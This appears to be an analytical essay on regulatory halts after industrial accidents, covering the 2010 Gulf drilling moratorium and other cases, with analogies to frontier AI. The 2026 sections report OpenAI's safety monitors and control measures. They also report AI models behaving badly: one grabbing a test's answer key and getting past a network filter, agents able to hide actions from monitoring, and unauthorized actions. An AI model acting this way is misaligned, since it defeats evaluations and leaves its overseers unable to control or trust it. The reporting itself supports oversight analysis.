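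The reviewers supported the limited halt, partly to reassure the public. They thought the broader halt would "not measurably reduce risk further" and would punish people who had acted responsibly. They noted that the industry had drilled more than 50,000 wells on the US outer continental shelf, over 2,000 of them in more than 1,000 feet of water, with only one other major pollution event from drilling, in 1969. Because the reviewers were experts in petroleum engineering, and several worked in or around the industry, they were well qualified to judge what to test, but not necessarily how much risk the public should accept.

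The department's inspector general traced the misleading sentence to a late-night edit. In the version that Interior sent to the White House, the halt was on the first page and the sentence about peer review was on the second, after a list of the safety recommendations. The White House's edited version put the two side by side (Kendall, *Report of Investigation*, 2010). That version came back at two or three in the morning on the day of publication, and the officials who checked it didn't notice the problem (Department of the Interior Office of Inspector General, *Federal Moratorium on Deepwater Drilling*, 2010). Salazar apologised to the reviewers by letter, by telephone and in person. The reviewers who were interviewed accepted that it was a mistake, although one added that he couldn't really know. Kendall found no definite breach of the federal rules on information quality.

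Despite the explanation, Republicans on a committee of the U.S. House of Representatives were still investigating how the edit had happened more than two years later. The original mistake probably did more damage than openly admitting that the experts disagreed would have. Officials are entitled to order a broader halt than their engineers recommend, but they then have to defend it as their own judgement. Salazar did so in July, after he had lost in court.

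### The second order and the slow restart

The injunction had little effect on drilling. On July 8 an appeals court refused to suspend Feldman's ruling while the government appealed, because no company seemed about to start drilling. A company has little reason to begin an expensive well if the government may order it to stop a few weeks later.

Salazar issued his second order on July 12, to run until November 30. It was written with Feldman's objections in mind. Legal Planet's *Interior hits the pause button again* (2010) noted that the order was about 30 pages long and drew on reports and analyses written since the explosion. This time Salazar considered narrower options and explained why he rejected them. He also defined the halt by equipment instead of the 500-foot threshold, covering wells that used a blowout preventer on the seabed or at the surface on a floating rig.

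On paper, that turned an industry-wide halt into a class halt, but it covered much the same wells because practically every deepwater operator used that equipment. Feldman wrote on September 1 that the new order made arguably no substantial changes. On September 29 the appeals court dismissed the government's appeal as moot, because Salazar had withdrawn the May order and there was nothing left to decide. No appeals court ever ruled on whether stopping all the rigs had been lawful. Feldman held the department in contempt in February 2011 for reimposing the halt, but the appeals court reversed him in 2012 because his injunction had not forbidden a new order. A regulator that loses in court on its reasoning can therefore sometimes reimpose nearly the same halt with better reasons.

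On October 12, 2010, Salazar ended the halt seven weeks early. His memo, the Department of the Interior's *Termination of the suspension of certain offshore permitting and drilling activities*, replaced it with restart conditions for each operator. Before drilling, a company had to comply with the new safety rules, and its chief executive had to certify that it did. The company also had to show written, enforceable commitments that equipment to contain a blowout would be available promptly. Government inspectors intended to visit each rig before it restarted.

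Few operators could meet these conditions at first, since the containment equipment wasn't ready and the regulator was still working out how to judge whether a company had access to enough of it. On February 28, 2011, the department approved the first permit for a well of the kind it had suspended. It went to Noble Energy, which had arranged to use a containment system from a group led by the contractor Helix. The formal halts had lasted 135 days, including the gap created by the injunction, and another 139 days passed before that first permit. Some companies called the new requirements a "de facto moratorium", according to IADC's *Moratorium, Jobs, and Oil Revenue*, which reproduces the account of the president's commission on the spill.

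### Forecasts and measured losses

Estimates of the jobs at stake varied widely, mostly because of disagreement over whether employers would lay off idle rig crews and how far the damage would spread to other businesses. Economists usually estimate that spread with a multiplier, a number that converts lost spending in one industry into total losses, including those of its suppliers and of the shops where its workers spend their wages.

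Joseph Mason, a finance professor at Louisiana State University, produced an early forecast in the Institute for Energy Research's *The Economic Cost of a Moratorium* (2010). The Hayride's *Author estimates economic after-effects could be worse than that of the oil* reported that the American Energy Alliance, an advocacy group, had commissioned it. In September the federal agencies surveyed rig operators about what they had actually done. The agencies estimated that operators would spend $1.8 billion less over six months, then reduced the multiplier to 40–60% of its normal size. Knowledge Problem's *Estimating job losses due to the deepwater drilling moratorium* objected that the good news in the agencies' figures was "achieved primarily by assumption". Mason replied with a much higher forecast, which API's *New Study* (2010) publicised on behalf of the oil industry. Kreutzer (2010), in *Gulf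 Job-Losses Hocus-Pocus*, gave an even higher estimate.

| Forecast | Gulf jobs lost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Interior Department, preliminary | 23,000 | Employers lay off all the affected workers |
| Mason, July (The Hayride) | 8,000 | Regional multipliers |
| Federal agencies, September | 8,000 to 12,000 | Survey of rig operators, with a reduced multiplier |
| Mason, September (API) | 19,536 | Apparently the full multiplier |
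| Kreutzer, September | 20,000 to 40,000 | The agencies' own logic, applied consistently in his view |

Mason's September figure of 19,536 looks like the agencies' estimate without their reduction, since 40% of it is about 7,800 and 60% is about 11,700. The two sides therefore nearly agreed on how much less the rigs would spend, and disagreed only about how that would affect everyone else.

Measured losses were much smaller than the higher forecasts. The agencies found that employment in the five Louisiana parishes most dependent on deepwater drilling rose by 0.7% between April and July, about the same as nationally. By mid-September, only 820 of more than 300,000 unemployment claimants in Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas attributed their claims to the halt. These counts omit self-employed workers, who could not claim, and people whose employers kept them on with little to do. Most drilling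 companies had retained their crews, and the agencies estimated that average employment on the rigs fell by about 2,000.

The spill also created work, which makes the halt's effect hard to isolate. Thousands of people were cleaning beaches and skimming oil, and BP set up a $100 million fund for idled rig workers. In *The Labor Market Effects of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Oil Drilling Moratorium* (2014), the economist Joseph Aldy compared changes in employment and wages along the Gulf Coast with changes elsewhere in the region. He found a net gain in Louisiana's oil-producing coastal parishes. His result shows that the spill, the clean-up and the halt together did not cause the predicted collapse, but the clean-up may have offset losses from the halt.

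Fears that the rigs would leave the Gulf also proved exaggerated, at least at first. By late August, only two of the 33 had gone, according to a *New York Times* report that Drew quotes. Departures were a clear case of displaced work and potentially the most lasting harm, because a rig that moves to Brazil or West Africa takes its jobs with it and may not return for years. Drew suggests that the plaintiffs' early victory may have encouraged companies to stay. If so, the ruling helped prevent the losses that Feldman had cited to justify it.

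The forecasts were less accurate on oil production, and they erred in the opposite direction by predicting too small a loss. The agencies expected the halt to reduce output by about 31,000 barrels a day in the last quarter of 2010 and 82,000 a day in 2011. According to the US Energy Information Administration, production in the federal waters of the Gulf fell by roughly 230,000 barrels a day, from about 1.55 million in 2010 to 1.32 million in 2011. The halt didn't cause all of that drop, because output from existing wells declines naturally. The agencies were also measuring the loss against a 2011 without a halt, not against 2010. But they had assumed that drilling would resume after six months, and slow permitting made the interruption considerably longer. The oil stayed in the ground, where companies could produce it later.

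### What the halt bought

By October, Salazar could cite new rules, better containment and restored capacity to clean up spills. The halt contributed to each to a different degree.

The halt probably mattered least for the new safety rules. On September 30 the department issued a drilling safety rule covering well design, drilling fluids and blowout preventers, and a workplace safety rule requiring each operator to have a system for managing hazards. The GAO's *Department of the Interior, Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement* (2010) noted that the drilling rule implemented measures from the May 27 report. Officials therefore knew much of what they wanted before the halt began. They had also issued some requirements by notice in June, while the lawsuit was in progress. The halt kept operators from drilling new wells under the old rules in the meantime, but the department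 could have written the new rules without it. Operators also had a year to set up their hazard-management systems, so some could drill again before having one.

The case is stronger for containment equipment. The major oil companies committed $1 billion to a system for capturing oil from a deepwater blowout, which the industry had not built in years of deepwater drilling. The spill gave them a strong reason to do so, but they also knew that they couldn't drill until they had satisfied the government, and Noble's permit shows the condition working. The government had this leverage because it refused permits to anyone without containment equipment, and it continued to do so after the halt ended. It could have imposed the same condition in June without setting a six-month term.

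BP capped its well in July and permanently sealed it on September 19, which freed the clean-up ships for other spills. Until then, halting drilling was the only way to avoid relying on those ships, and inspecting individual rigs could not have replaced the halt.

The halt ended before investigators had found the cause. They raised the blowout preventer from the seabed in early September. Det Norske Veritas, which examined it, reported in March 2011, five months after Salazar had let drilling resume, that the pipe inside had buckled and been pushed off-centre, so the blades could not cut it fully and seal the well. Other operators with similar blades had good reason to worry about that finding. The department's October rules addressed only the "suspected" causes. The halt had a fixed end date at first and later a set of restart conditions, none of which required understanding the accident.

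Later findings gave some support to Salazar's claim of a shared fault. The president's commission concluded in January 2011 that the root causes were systemic and might well recur without reform. It reasoned in part that BP's main contractors on the well, Transocean and Halliburton, worked for many other operators. Bromwich (2011), who took over the offshore regulator after the spill, similarly blamed complacency that had developed over decades in both government and industry. Neither conclusion was based on a check of every other operator's wells, so Feldman's complaint about the missing evidence was never fully answered.

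A narrower halt could probably have achieved most of this. Salazar considered letting lower-risk wells resume early if they met set criteria, but decided against it because the department didn't yet know what those criteria should be. He also rejected industry proposals to allow several types of well, such as those into reservoirs that companies had already mapped. His caution was reasonable in July, while BP's well was still leaking and nobody had spare ships, but less so after the well was capped. From then on, the department could have let each operator restart once it had tested its preventers and secured containment, which is more or less what it did in October. Feldman's suggestion of suspending individual rigs until they met the new rules would have worked poorly in June, because those rules did not yet cover containment. The reviewers proposed pausing the existing wells for tests,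 which would have found faulty preventers, but crews could then have resumed drilling with no way to deal with a second spill.

The reviewers counted a little over 2,000 US wells in more than 1,000 feet of water. One disaster among them implies a chance of about 1.6% of at least one more in 33 similar wells. BP later put its own total costs at about $65 billion, so the expected loss from drilling those 33 wells would be roughly $1.1 billion, compared with $1.8 billion in postponed drilling expenditure. Both figures overstate the halt's effects. Operators would eventually drill most of the wells, so the halt avoided only the part of the risk that the new precautions removed, and much of the $1.8 billion was delayed rather than lost. A rate based on one disaster could also easily be several times too high or too low. The most important question is whether the halt made later wells safer than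 they would have been anyway, because there would be many more than 33 of them.

### Deaths after Japan's reactor shutdowns

The drilling halt barely affected consumers, which was a big advantage over some other halts. Existing wells kept producing, and the agencies expected no noticeable effect on the price of oil, which is traded worldwide. Japan's nuclear halt affected consumers more. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, operators shut down one reactor after another for inspection and could not restart them. By May 2012, none was running. Utilities burned imported fossil fuels instead, and electricity prices rose.

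In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), the economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi looked for deaths caused by those higher prices. Prices had risen by as much as 38%, but far more in some regions than in others because Japan's regional utilities had relied on nuclear power to different degrees. They estimated how much less electricity people used when prices rose, then examined whether cold weather killed more people where and when electricity cost more, as it would if households were cutting back on heating to save money. They attributed at least 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 to the price increases in Japan's 21 largest cities, home to 28% of the population. By comparison, they cited 1,232 deaths from the evacuation around Fukushima and none yet from radiation.

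The method is sensible because it compares regions that experienced the same national events but different price increases. But the shutdown wasn't the only thing raising prices. The yen weakened from late 2012, which made imported fuel more expensive, and regions that had lost more nuclear power had to buy more of it. Higher prices also may not fully explain the deaths. Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka, in *Energy Saving May Kill* (2023), studied the government's campaigns to save electricity after the shutdowns, using the different targets it set for each region. They found that the campaigns explained most of the fall in consumption and increased deaths, particularly on very hot days, because people used less air conditioning. The two studies differ on how the shutdown mainly led to deaths, but both found that using less electricity was dangerous.

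Neidell and his colleagues' comparison with the accident is less convincing as an argument against the halt. Stopping the other reactors could prevent accidents there, not save anyone at Fukushima, and nobody knows how many accidents there would have been. The comparison also doesn't show whether the government could have prevented many of the deaths by subsidising heating for poorer households while the reactors stayed off. However, the 1,280 deaths don't include any caused by air pollution from burning extra fossil fuel.

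Much of the difference between the two halts comes from what they stopped. The Gulf order delayed new wells, while Japan's shutdown took away electricity that people were already using to keep warm. A halt on frontier training would be closer to the Gulf order, since people could keep using existing models. Withdrawing models that hospitals or businesses already depend on could cause harm more like that of Japan's shutdown, and it might be just as hard to see.

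## Halting one operator while its rivals continue

If Salazar had stopped only BP in 2010, the other companies drilling in the Gulf could have continued. Other regulators have halted only a single operator after an accident, and in 2026 OpenAI twice imposed such a halt on itself.

### The case for the narrow halt, and its two risks

A regulator needs less evidence to stop one operator than to stop an industry. It has to show only that something is wrong at one company, and the accident usually provides much of that evidence. An order against BP alone would have avoided the trouble the US government had in court in 2010.

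Halting one operator also costs less than halting the whole industry, as long as the other operators have enough spare capacity to serve its customers. The cost falls mostly on the operator that had the accident. A company that expects to lose weeks of work while its rivals carry on has a strong reason to be careful, and an industry-wide halt weakens that incentive.

The first risk is that rivals have the same fault and go on working with it, as Wyeth may have done in 1955 while officials were withdrawing only Cutter's vaccine. The second is displaced work, and how much that matters depends on who takes the work over. Suppose, with invented figures, that the halted operator has a serious accident in 2 of every 1,000 jobs, and that 60% of its jobs move to a rival while the rest wait. If the rival has an accident in 1 of every 1,000 jobs, then 1,000 affected jobs lead to 0.6 accidents during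 the halt instead of 2. If the rival's rate is 4 in 1,000, they lead to 2.4, and the halt has made things worse. A narrow halt reduces accidents while it lasts if

share of work that moves × rival's accident rate < halted operator's accident rate

This leaves out the postponed jobs, which will be done later, ideally after the fault is fixed. It also assumes that the rival's accident rate stays the same. A rival that hires hurriedly to take on extra work may become more dangerous on its existing jobs.

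### Chevron in Brazil, 2011

On November 7, 2011, Chevron was drilling in the Frade field, off the coast of Rio de Janeiro state, when it hit higher pressure than it had expected. Oil escaped from the well into the surrounding rock and came up through cracks in the seabed. Brazil's oil regulator, the ANP, put the spill at about 3,700 barrels, less than a thousandth of what came out of the Macondo well. On November 23, the ANP suspended all of Chevron's drilling in Brazil. The other operators kept drilling, including Petrobras, the state-controlled company that produced most of the country's oil.

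Chevron also continued to pump oil from the wells it had already drilled at Frade. In March 2012 it found more oil seeping from the seabed and shut the field down itself, so the original halt had probably covered too few of Chevron's activities. The field had been producing around 60,000 barrels a day, about 3% of Brazil's output, so the country could easily manage without it. The ANP concluded in July 2012 that Chevron could have prevented the spill, and later fined it about 35 million reais (about $17 million). Chevron restarted production in 2013.

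The rig belonged to Transocean, which had also owned the Deepwater Horizon. In mid-2012 a Brazilian appeals court ordered Chevron and Transocean to stop work throughout the country. Transocean had about ten rigs there, several of them drilling for Petrobras, so the order was closer to a halt on every operator that used Transocean than a halt on Chevron alone. The ANP opposed the order. It had investigated the accident and blamed the way Chevron planned the well, which was a reason to let Transocean keep working for its other customers. In September 2012 a higher court let Transocean continue everywhere except Frade.

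### ValuJet, 1996

ValuJet was a fast-growing, Atlanta-based low-fare airline. On May 11, 1996, its Flight 592 caught fire soon after leaving Miami and crashed in the Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. A maintenance contractor, SabreTech, had sent old oxygen generators as cargo without the safety caps that would have kept them from going off. The generators, which supply passengers' emergency masks, make oxygen through a chemical reaction that gives off intense heat. The heat started the fire, and the oxygen fed it.

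The transportation secretary at first assured the public that ValuJet was safe. Over the following weeks, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) inspected the airline intensively and found serious maintenance problems. ValuJet agreed to stop flying on June 17, 37 days after the crash, which shows that even a halt limited to one airline can be slow to begin. In February, before the crash, FAA staff had suggested in an internal memo that the agency consider making ValuJet requalify for its certificate. The airline resumed flying with a much smaller fleet on September 30, after 105 days on the ground. The next year it merged with a smaller airline, AirTran, and took its name.

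Other airlines had part of the same problem. SabreTech's generators had travelled in a "class D" hold, a sealed compartment meant to smother a fire by cutting off its air. The hold had no smoke detector or extinguisher, and it couldn't smother a fire fed by oxygen from the generators. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US crashes, had asked for detectors and extinguishers in such holds years earlier, but the FAA had refused, largely because of the cost. In 1997 the board listed that refusal among the causes of the crash, along with the failings of SabreTech and ValuJet. The FAA ordered the change in 1998 for about 3,000 aircraft and gave the airlines three years to make it.

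Grounding ValuJet did nothing for passengers on other airlines. They benefited much more from a separate federal ban on carrying oxygen generators as cargo on passenger flights, which came within weeks of the crash. The ban applied to every airline without requiring any to stop flying.

Many of ValuJet's customers could switch to Delta, the dominant airline in Atlanta, and were probably safer there. Others had chosen ValuJet because it was cheap, and some of them probably drove instead. Driving kills far more people per mile than flying does.

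### Cruise, 2023

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but still hit her. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. On October 24, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver. Waymo, Cruise's main rival, kept carrying passengers in the same city.

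The department complained partly about Cruise's conduct, saying the company hadn't shown it the footage of the dragging at their first meeting. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had tried to play the whole video over a poor connection but had not mentioned the dragging aloud. Waymo had no part in that. It had also written its own software, so there was no particular reason to expect the same technical fault, although its cars might have mishandled such an unusual collision in some other way. Of the three cases, this one gives the best grounds for stopping a single company.

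The Cruise halt also did the most damage to the operator. Cruise stopped its driverless cars in other states two days later, its chief executive resigned in November 2023, and it never brought its driverless taxi service back. General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

Waymo went from just over 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to more than 100,000 in August 2024. The halt may not explain this growth, because Waymo had said in May 2023, five months before the accident, that it expected to grow roughly tenfold by the following summer. The rides that did move from Cruise to Waymo probably didn't make anyone less safe. Waymo's own research with the insurer Swiss Re, covering about 25 million miles, found around 90% fewer injury claims than for human drivers over the same distance. However, the halt left San Francisco with one driverless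 taxi company instead of two.

### Whether rivals gain or suffer

Waymo faced less competition, but an accident can also hurt companies that had nothing to do with it. Economists call this a spillover effect: one operator's incident harms its rivals' sales, value or reputation, usually because customers or investors suspect the rivals of having the same problem. A competitive effect is what rivals gain when customers leave the operator in trouble. Both can happen at once, and most studies can only show which was larger.

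In *Contagion and Competitive Intra-Industry Effects of Bankruptcy Announcements* (1992), Larry Lang and René Stulz measured whether a company's failure hurts its competitors more than it helps them. They studied how competitors' share prices moved around the announcements of 59 large US bankruptcies between 1970 and 1989, after allowing for movements in the market as a whole. On average, competitors lost about 1% of their value, so the harm from spillover was larger than the gain from a rival's failure. The losses were worst where competitors were heavily in debt and where their shares normally rose and fell with those of the bankrupt company. In industries with few firms and little debt, competitors gained around 2%. The same reasoning applies to accidents, though they differ from bankruptcies. Bad news about one company is bad for similar companies, unless there are so few of them that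 each can expect a good share of its customers.

Customers reacted even more strongly to dangerous toys. In 2007 US authorities recalled millions of toys, many of them made in China, mostly because of lead in the paint. Seth Freedman, Melissa Kearney and Mara Lederman, in *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects* (2012), compared that year's Christmas sales with earlier years', by type of toy and by manufacturer. Sales of infant and preschool toys fell by roughly a quarter even at manufacturers that had recalled nothing. Yet companies that recalled one type of toy did not lose unusually many sales of their other types. Parents, who couldn't test the paint themselves, evidently took the recalls as information about a kind of toy more than about a company.

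In September 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to reduce emissions only during official tests. In *Firms and Collective Reputation* (2023), Rüdiger Bachmann and his co-authors used a statistical model of US car purchases to estimate what would have sold without the scandal. They estimated that the other German carmakers, including BMW and Mercedes-Benz, lost US sales of about 105,000 vehicles, worth $5.2 billion. Most of the loss came from damage to the reputation of German cars, and some came from buyers avoiding diesel. Customers who switched from Volkswagen to another German make offset only part of it.

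In 2015, buyers who suspected German carmakers other than Volkswagen had no direct evidence against them. But in 2020 Daimler, which made Mercedes-Benz cars, agreed to pay US authorities about $1.5 billion over emissions software in its diesels. Suspicion that spills over to rivals can therefore be a reasonable guess about shared fault, even when it is unfair to some of them.

After a crash, an airline's passengers may switch to its rivals, but people may also fly less overall. In *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes* (1998), Jean-Claude Bosch, Woodrow Eckard and Vijay Singal tested for both effects by comparing airlines' share prices after crashes. Rivals that flew many of the same routes as the airline that crashed did better than rivals that flew few of them, which had little chance of gaining its passengers and still suffered if people flew less.

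The spillover effect tends to be stronger when customers can't tell good operators from bad ones and can buy something else instead. The competitive effect tends to be stronger when there are few operators, customers need the service anyway, and the fault looks specific to one company. Halting only one operator shifts the balance towards the competitive effect, because it takes that operator's product off the market and customers may conclude that the regulator has cleared the others, even if nobody has checked them.

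Frontier AI has few developers, and customers can switch between them in minutes, which suggests a competitive effect in which rivals gain customers. But the developers use much the same technology, so a bad enough incident at one could make customers wary of all of them. Unlike in every case above, a company whose training is halted can keep selling its existing models, so its rivals gain only later, if its next model is late or worse than it would have been.

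### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

Nobody ordered OpenAI to stop, but its own rules left it little choice. OpenAI said it slowed down because of the Hugging Face incident and because it determined on August 7 that Astra might be at the "Critical" level for hacking. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes this level as the ability to find and exploit serious flaws in well-defended systems without help. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that the company's policy had committed it to pausing development once a model reached that level, and that OpenAI had never before paused any of its development over safety.

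The two-week stop, announced on August 18, applied only to OpenAI and covered reinforcement learning on the newest models it meant to release. The company's largest planned run stayed on hold after the two weeks, and so did many jobs involving Astra, until engineers could move them to better-isolated systems. Smaller training runs and tests continued, along with other research and work on products for customers, so the pause affected only part of the company's work.

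The new monitoring will probably cost OpenAI more in the long run than the two weeks did. Before the summer, the company mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest. The new rules cover far more, including every use of Astra with tools. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at each token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI models, which examine the model's actions and any written reasoning. If one of these flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

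OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models, though this varies widely between jobs. If monitoring covered a quarter of the computing OpenAI uses to run models, the total would rise by 5%. The Next Web notes that the company hasn't disclosed the actual share, but it told reporters that it would not pass the cost on to customers. By comparison, outside experts consulted by Fortune thought that investigating the Hugging Face break-in had used between $4 million and $15 million of computing.

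OpenAI moved some of the capacity freed by the pause to other work. In remarks quoted on thezvi's blog, Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the company had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and the new monitoring. A drilling company has no such use for an idle rig, so halting training may waste less than halting drilling.

### The pause from September 20 to October 1

The second pause followed an incident on September 20, when a model was asked to identify a person from clues in a blog post, using only a stored copy of the web. When its search tool returned nothing useful, it wrote code to query other search engines, but this failed. It then guessed that the question came from BrowseComp, a public test of how well agents find obscure information. According to IANS, it downloaded the test's questions and marking script from the stored copy and searched them for the answer.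 It also got through the network filter to a live chatbot.

OpenAI reported that the training had correctly penalised this behaviour. That is worrying, because a badly designed reward, the obvious explanation, would have been simple to correct. A penalty teaches a model to do something less often over many attempts but doesn't prevent any particular attempt, so OpenAI still needed the filter to work.

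OpenAI stopped the affected run that day, and by September 25 it had extended the halt to its internal work on all its most capable models. Customers could still use the models it had already released. OpenAI said it expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI developed, Condon reported.

OpenAI resumed work on October 1, 11 days after the escape, with two main changes. Frontier training no longer had access to the live internet. OpenAI had also directed teams of AI agents to try to break out of its restricted environments, and had fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported the restart on October 23, when the company described it publicly.

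One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many other companies use. An attacker could send it malicious data and run code on the receiving computer, including on systems that used popular web software such as Node.js. Brotli's developers had corrected the mistake in their source code in February, without knowing that it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. They released one after OpenAI told them about the flaw. One developer's pause therefore uncovered a flaw in software that its rivals may well have used too. Any that did could benefit without halting because OpenAI disclosed the flaw. If OpenAI had patched its own copy without telling anyone, the halt would have protected only OpenAI.

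Outsiders had less chance to judge whether OpenAI was ready to restart. On October 22 the evaluators METR and Redwood Research published the results of a review from earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since patched all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. A model that can hide from monitoring undermines one of the main protections OpenAI relied on when it resumed.

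### Anthropic's argument for carrying on

On August 14, four days before OpenAI announced its first pause, Anthropic published a 186-page assessment of its models. The company said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in the assessment.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that the misalignment it already knows about should do little harm, and that it is very unlikely to have missed a severe and general misalignment. If any of that is wrong, Anthropic thinks monitoring and restrictions on what models can reach are likely to prevent a catastrophe, though it is less sure of this for misalignment it has failed to notice. If all of this holds, a pause adds little, and OpenAI would be halting because of weaknesses in its own controls, which would make a single-operator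 halt the right response.

Anthropic acknowledged that this could fail if models recognize tests more often than it believes, or if dangerous abilities appear suddenly as models grow. It was also less confident about Model 2, an unreleased model, than it had been in earlier reports. Its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in what models could do, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). This weakens the case for continuing, since several of the layers depend on knowing what the models can do.

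By September 1, less than three weeks after Anthropic's August assessment, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) reported that the company had halted part of its own training. This doesn't strictly contradict the assessment, which depended on the safeguards working. But anyone who had relied on it in mid-August to confine a halt to OpenAI would have had to reconsider by the end of the month.

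### Releases and market share since the pauses

An analyst who goes by ChrisGPT told Axios in August that if Anthropic didn't pause while everyone else did, it would most likely reach artificial general intelligence first. That would be the most serious kind of displaced work, because the lead in a dangerous technology would pass to whichever company declined to stop. This didn't obviously happen over the following months, partly because Anthropic soon slowed down too.

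OpenAI's pauses had little visible effect on its sales. GPT-6 Astra, the model whose hacking ability had helped prompt the August pause, was on sale by September 11. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that so many people used the model that OpenAI ran short of computing power and stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. OpenAI's accidents therefore do not seem to have driven its customers away, at least in the short run.

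The clearest delay came on September 28, when OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks but was too prone to unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". This was a judgement about one model, and OpenAI would probably have made it with or without a pause in training. OpenAI was releasing new models again by November 5, when it introduced GPT-6 Cyber.

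Anthropic has since gone further than it did in August. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed a delay in training on November 30. He also announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Two rivals had each halted work within about three and a half months without a regulator's order, but they stopped only some of their own work, and they stopped different activities at different times.

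The effect of these pauses would be hard to detect in market share. Both companies slowed down, and a shortage of computers limited OpenAI's sales for at least part of the period. The two halts in training were also short, and Altman had said that the August pause would affect later releases, not the models about to come out. If OpenAI did lose ground, the most likely cause is the delay to its largest training run, which it was still holding back after the two weeks ended. Customers would notice that delay only when the resulting model was late.

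## Halting everyone who shares a part, design or supplier, and deciding when to restart

A class halt falls between stopping one operator and stopping them all. The regulator identifies the suspected cause of the incident, stops only the operators exposed to it, and widens or narrows the class as evidence comes in.

Naming the mechanism of a failure is the hard part, because one failure usually fits several descriptions. Regulators have often halted a small group of operators and asked a larger group to check for the fault while continuing to operate.

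### Bolts on the seabed, 2013

On December 18, 2012, a Transocean ship was drilling for Chevron in the Gulf of Mexico when the pipe assembly above its blowout preventer broke loose. All 36 bolts in the connector had failed. About 432 barrels of drilling fluid escaped, but no oil. GE had supplied the bolts, and a subcontractor had plated them with zinc. Plating can leave hydrogen in steel, which makes the steel brittle unless baking removes the hydrogen. The subcontractor was following the 1998 edition of a standard, which didn't require baking for such bolts, although the 2007 edition did.

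On January 25, 2013, the manufacturer told the offshore regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which rigs might have the bad bolts. According to BSEE's *Lower Marine Riser Package (LMRP) Connector Failure* (2013), the agency emailed the operators of those rigs that were then working in the Gulf. They had to make their wells safe, bring the equipment to the surface and stop work until they had fitted properly treated bolts or an independent expert had certified the old ones. BSEE urged all other operators to check which bolts their rigs had.

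The Maritime Executive's *One-Third of U.S. Gulf Drilling Rigs to Be Inspected for Faulty Bolts* (2013) counted 24 rigs in the class and reported that operators did not have to stop immediately, which was true under the general alert but not under the emails. Pacific Drilling, whose rigs were outside the class, told Marine Technology News that it was still drilling and was inspecting its bolts anyway.

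The class turned out to be too narrow. GE sent out 10,982 replacement bolts, but BSEE's *QC-FIT Evaluation of Connector and Bolt Failures* (2014) noted that these were as hard as the ones that had broken. Very hard steel cracks more easily in this way, and an investigation had already attributed a similar failure in 2003 to hardness. GE disagreed that its new bolts were at risk and said an outside reviewer had approved them. In July 2014 a connector from another manufacturer failed, apparently because a subcontractor had made studs that were too hard or badly heat-treated. By the time BSEE published *Connector and Bolt Failures* (2016), it knew of failures in equipment from all three main manufacturers and suspected an industry-wide problem.

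BSEE could have described the fault as certain batches of GE bolts, as any bolts that nobody had baked, as very hard bolts used underwater, or as critical parts from subcontractors whom nobody audits. The last description applied because GE audited only its direct suppliers, and the company that did the plating was two tiers below them. BSEE chose the first and narrowest, which was reasonable in January 2013 because only that description had a list of affected rigs. Stopping every rig with hard bolts would have been a much larger halt, based on a disputed theory. But BSEE could have required the other manufacturers' customers to test their bolts while they kept drilling. In 2016 it was still only recommending that operators check their paperwork.

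### One make of reactor, 1979

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the reactor's core melted.

The next day, an environmental group petitioned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to suspend the licences of all pressurised water reactors, the most common type in the United States, according to the NRC's *Suspension of All Operating Licenses (Generic Letter 79-64)* (1979). Some critics wanted every nuclear plant closed, as TIME's *Nixing Nukes* reported, while others worried about losing so much electricity just before summer.

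The commission limited the shutdown to reactors designed by Babcock & Wilcox, the company that had designed Three Mile Island's. Other plants had seven of these, out of about 70 licensed reactors nationwide. Their steam generators held unusually little water and could boil dry within minutes if the supply failed, so operators had less time to correct a mistake. The same kind of valve had also stuck open in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, a Babcock & Wilcox plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling. That reactor was running at low power and suffered no damage.

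The utilities agreed in late April to shut down the seven reactors, or to keep them shut if they were already off, and the commission confirmed this in formal orders in May. Before restarting, each utility had to make its backup water supply more reliable, make the reactor shut down automatically if the main supply failed, and retrain its operators. The commission cleared the last of the seven in early July.

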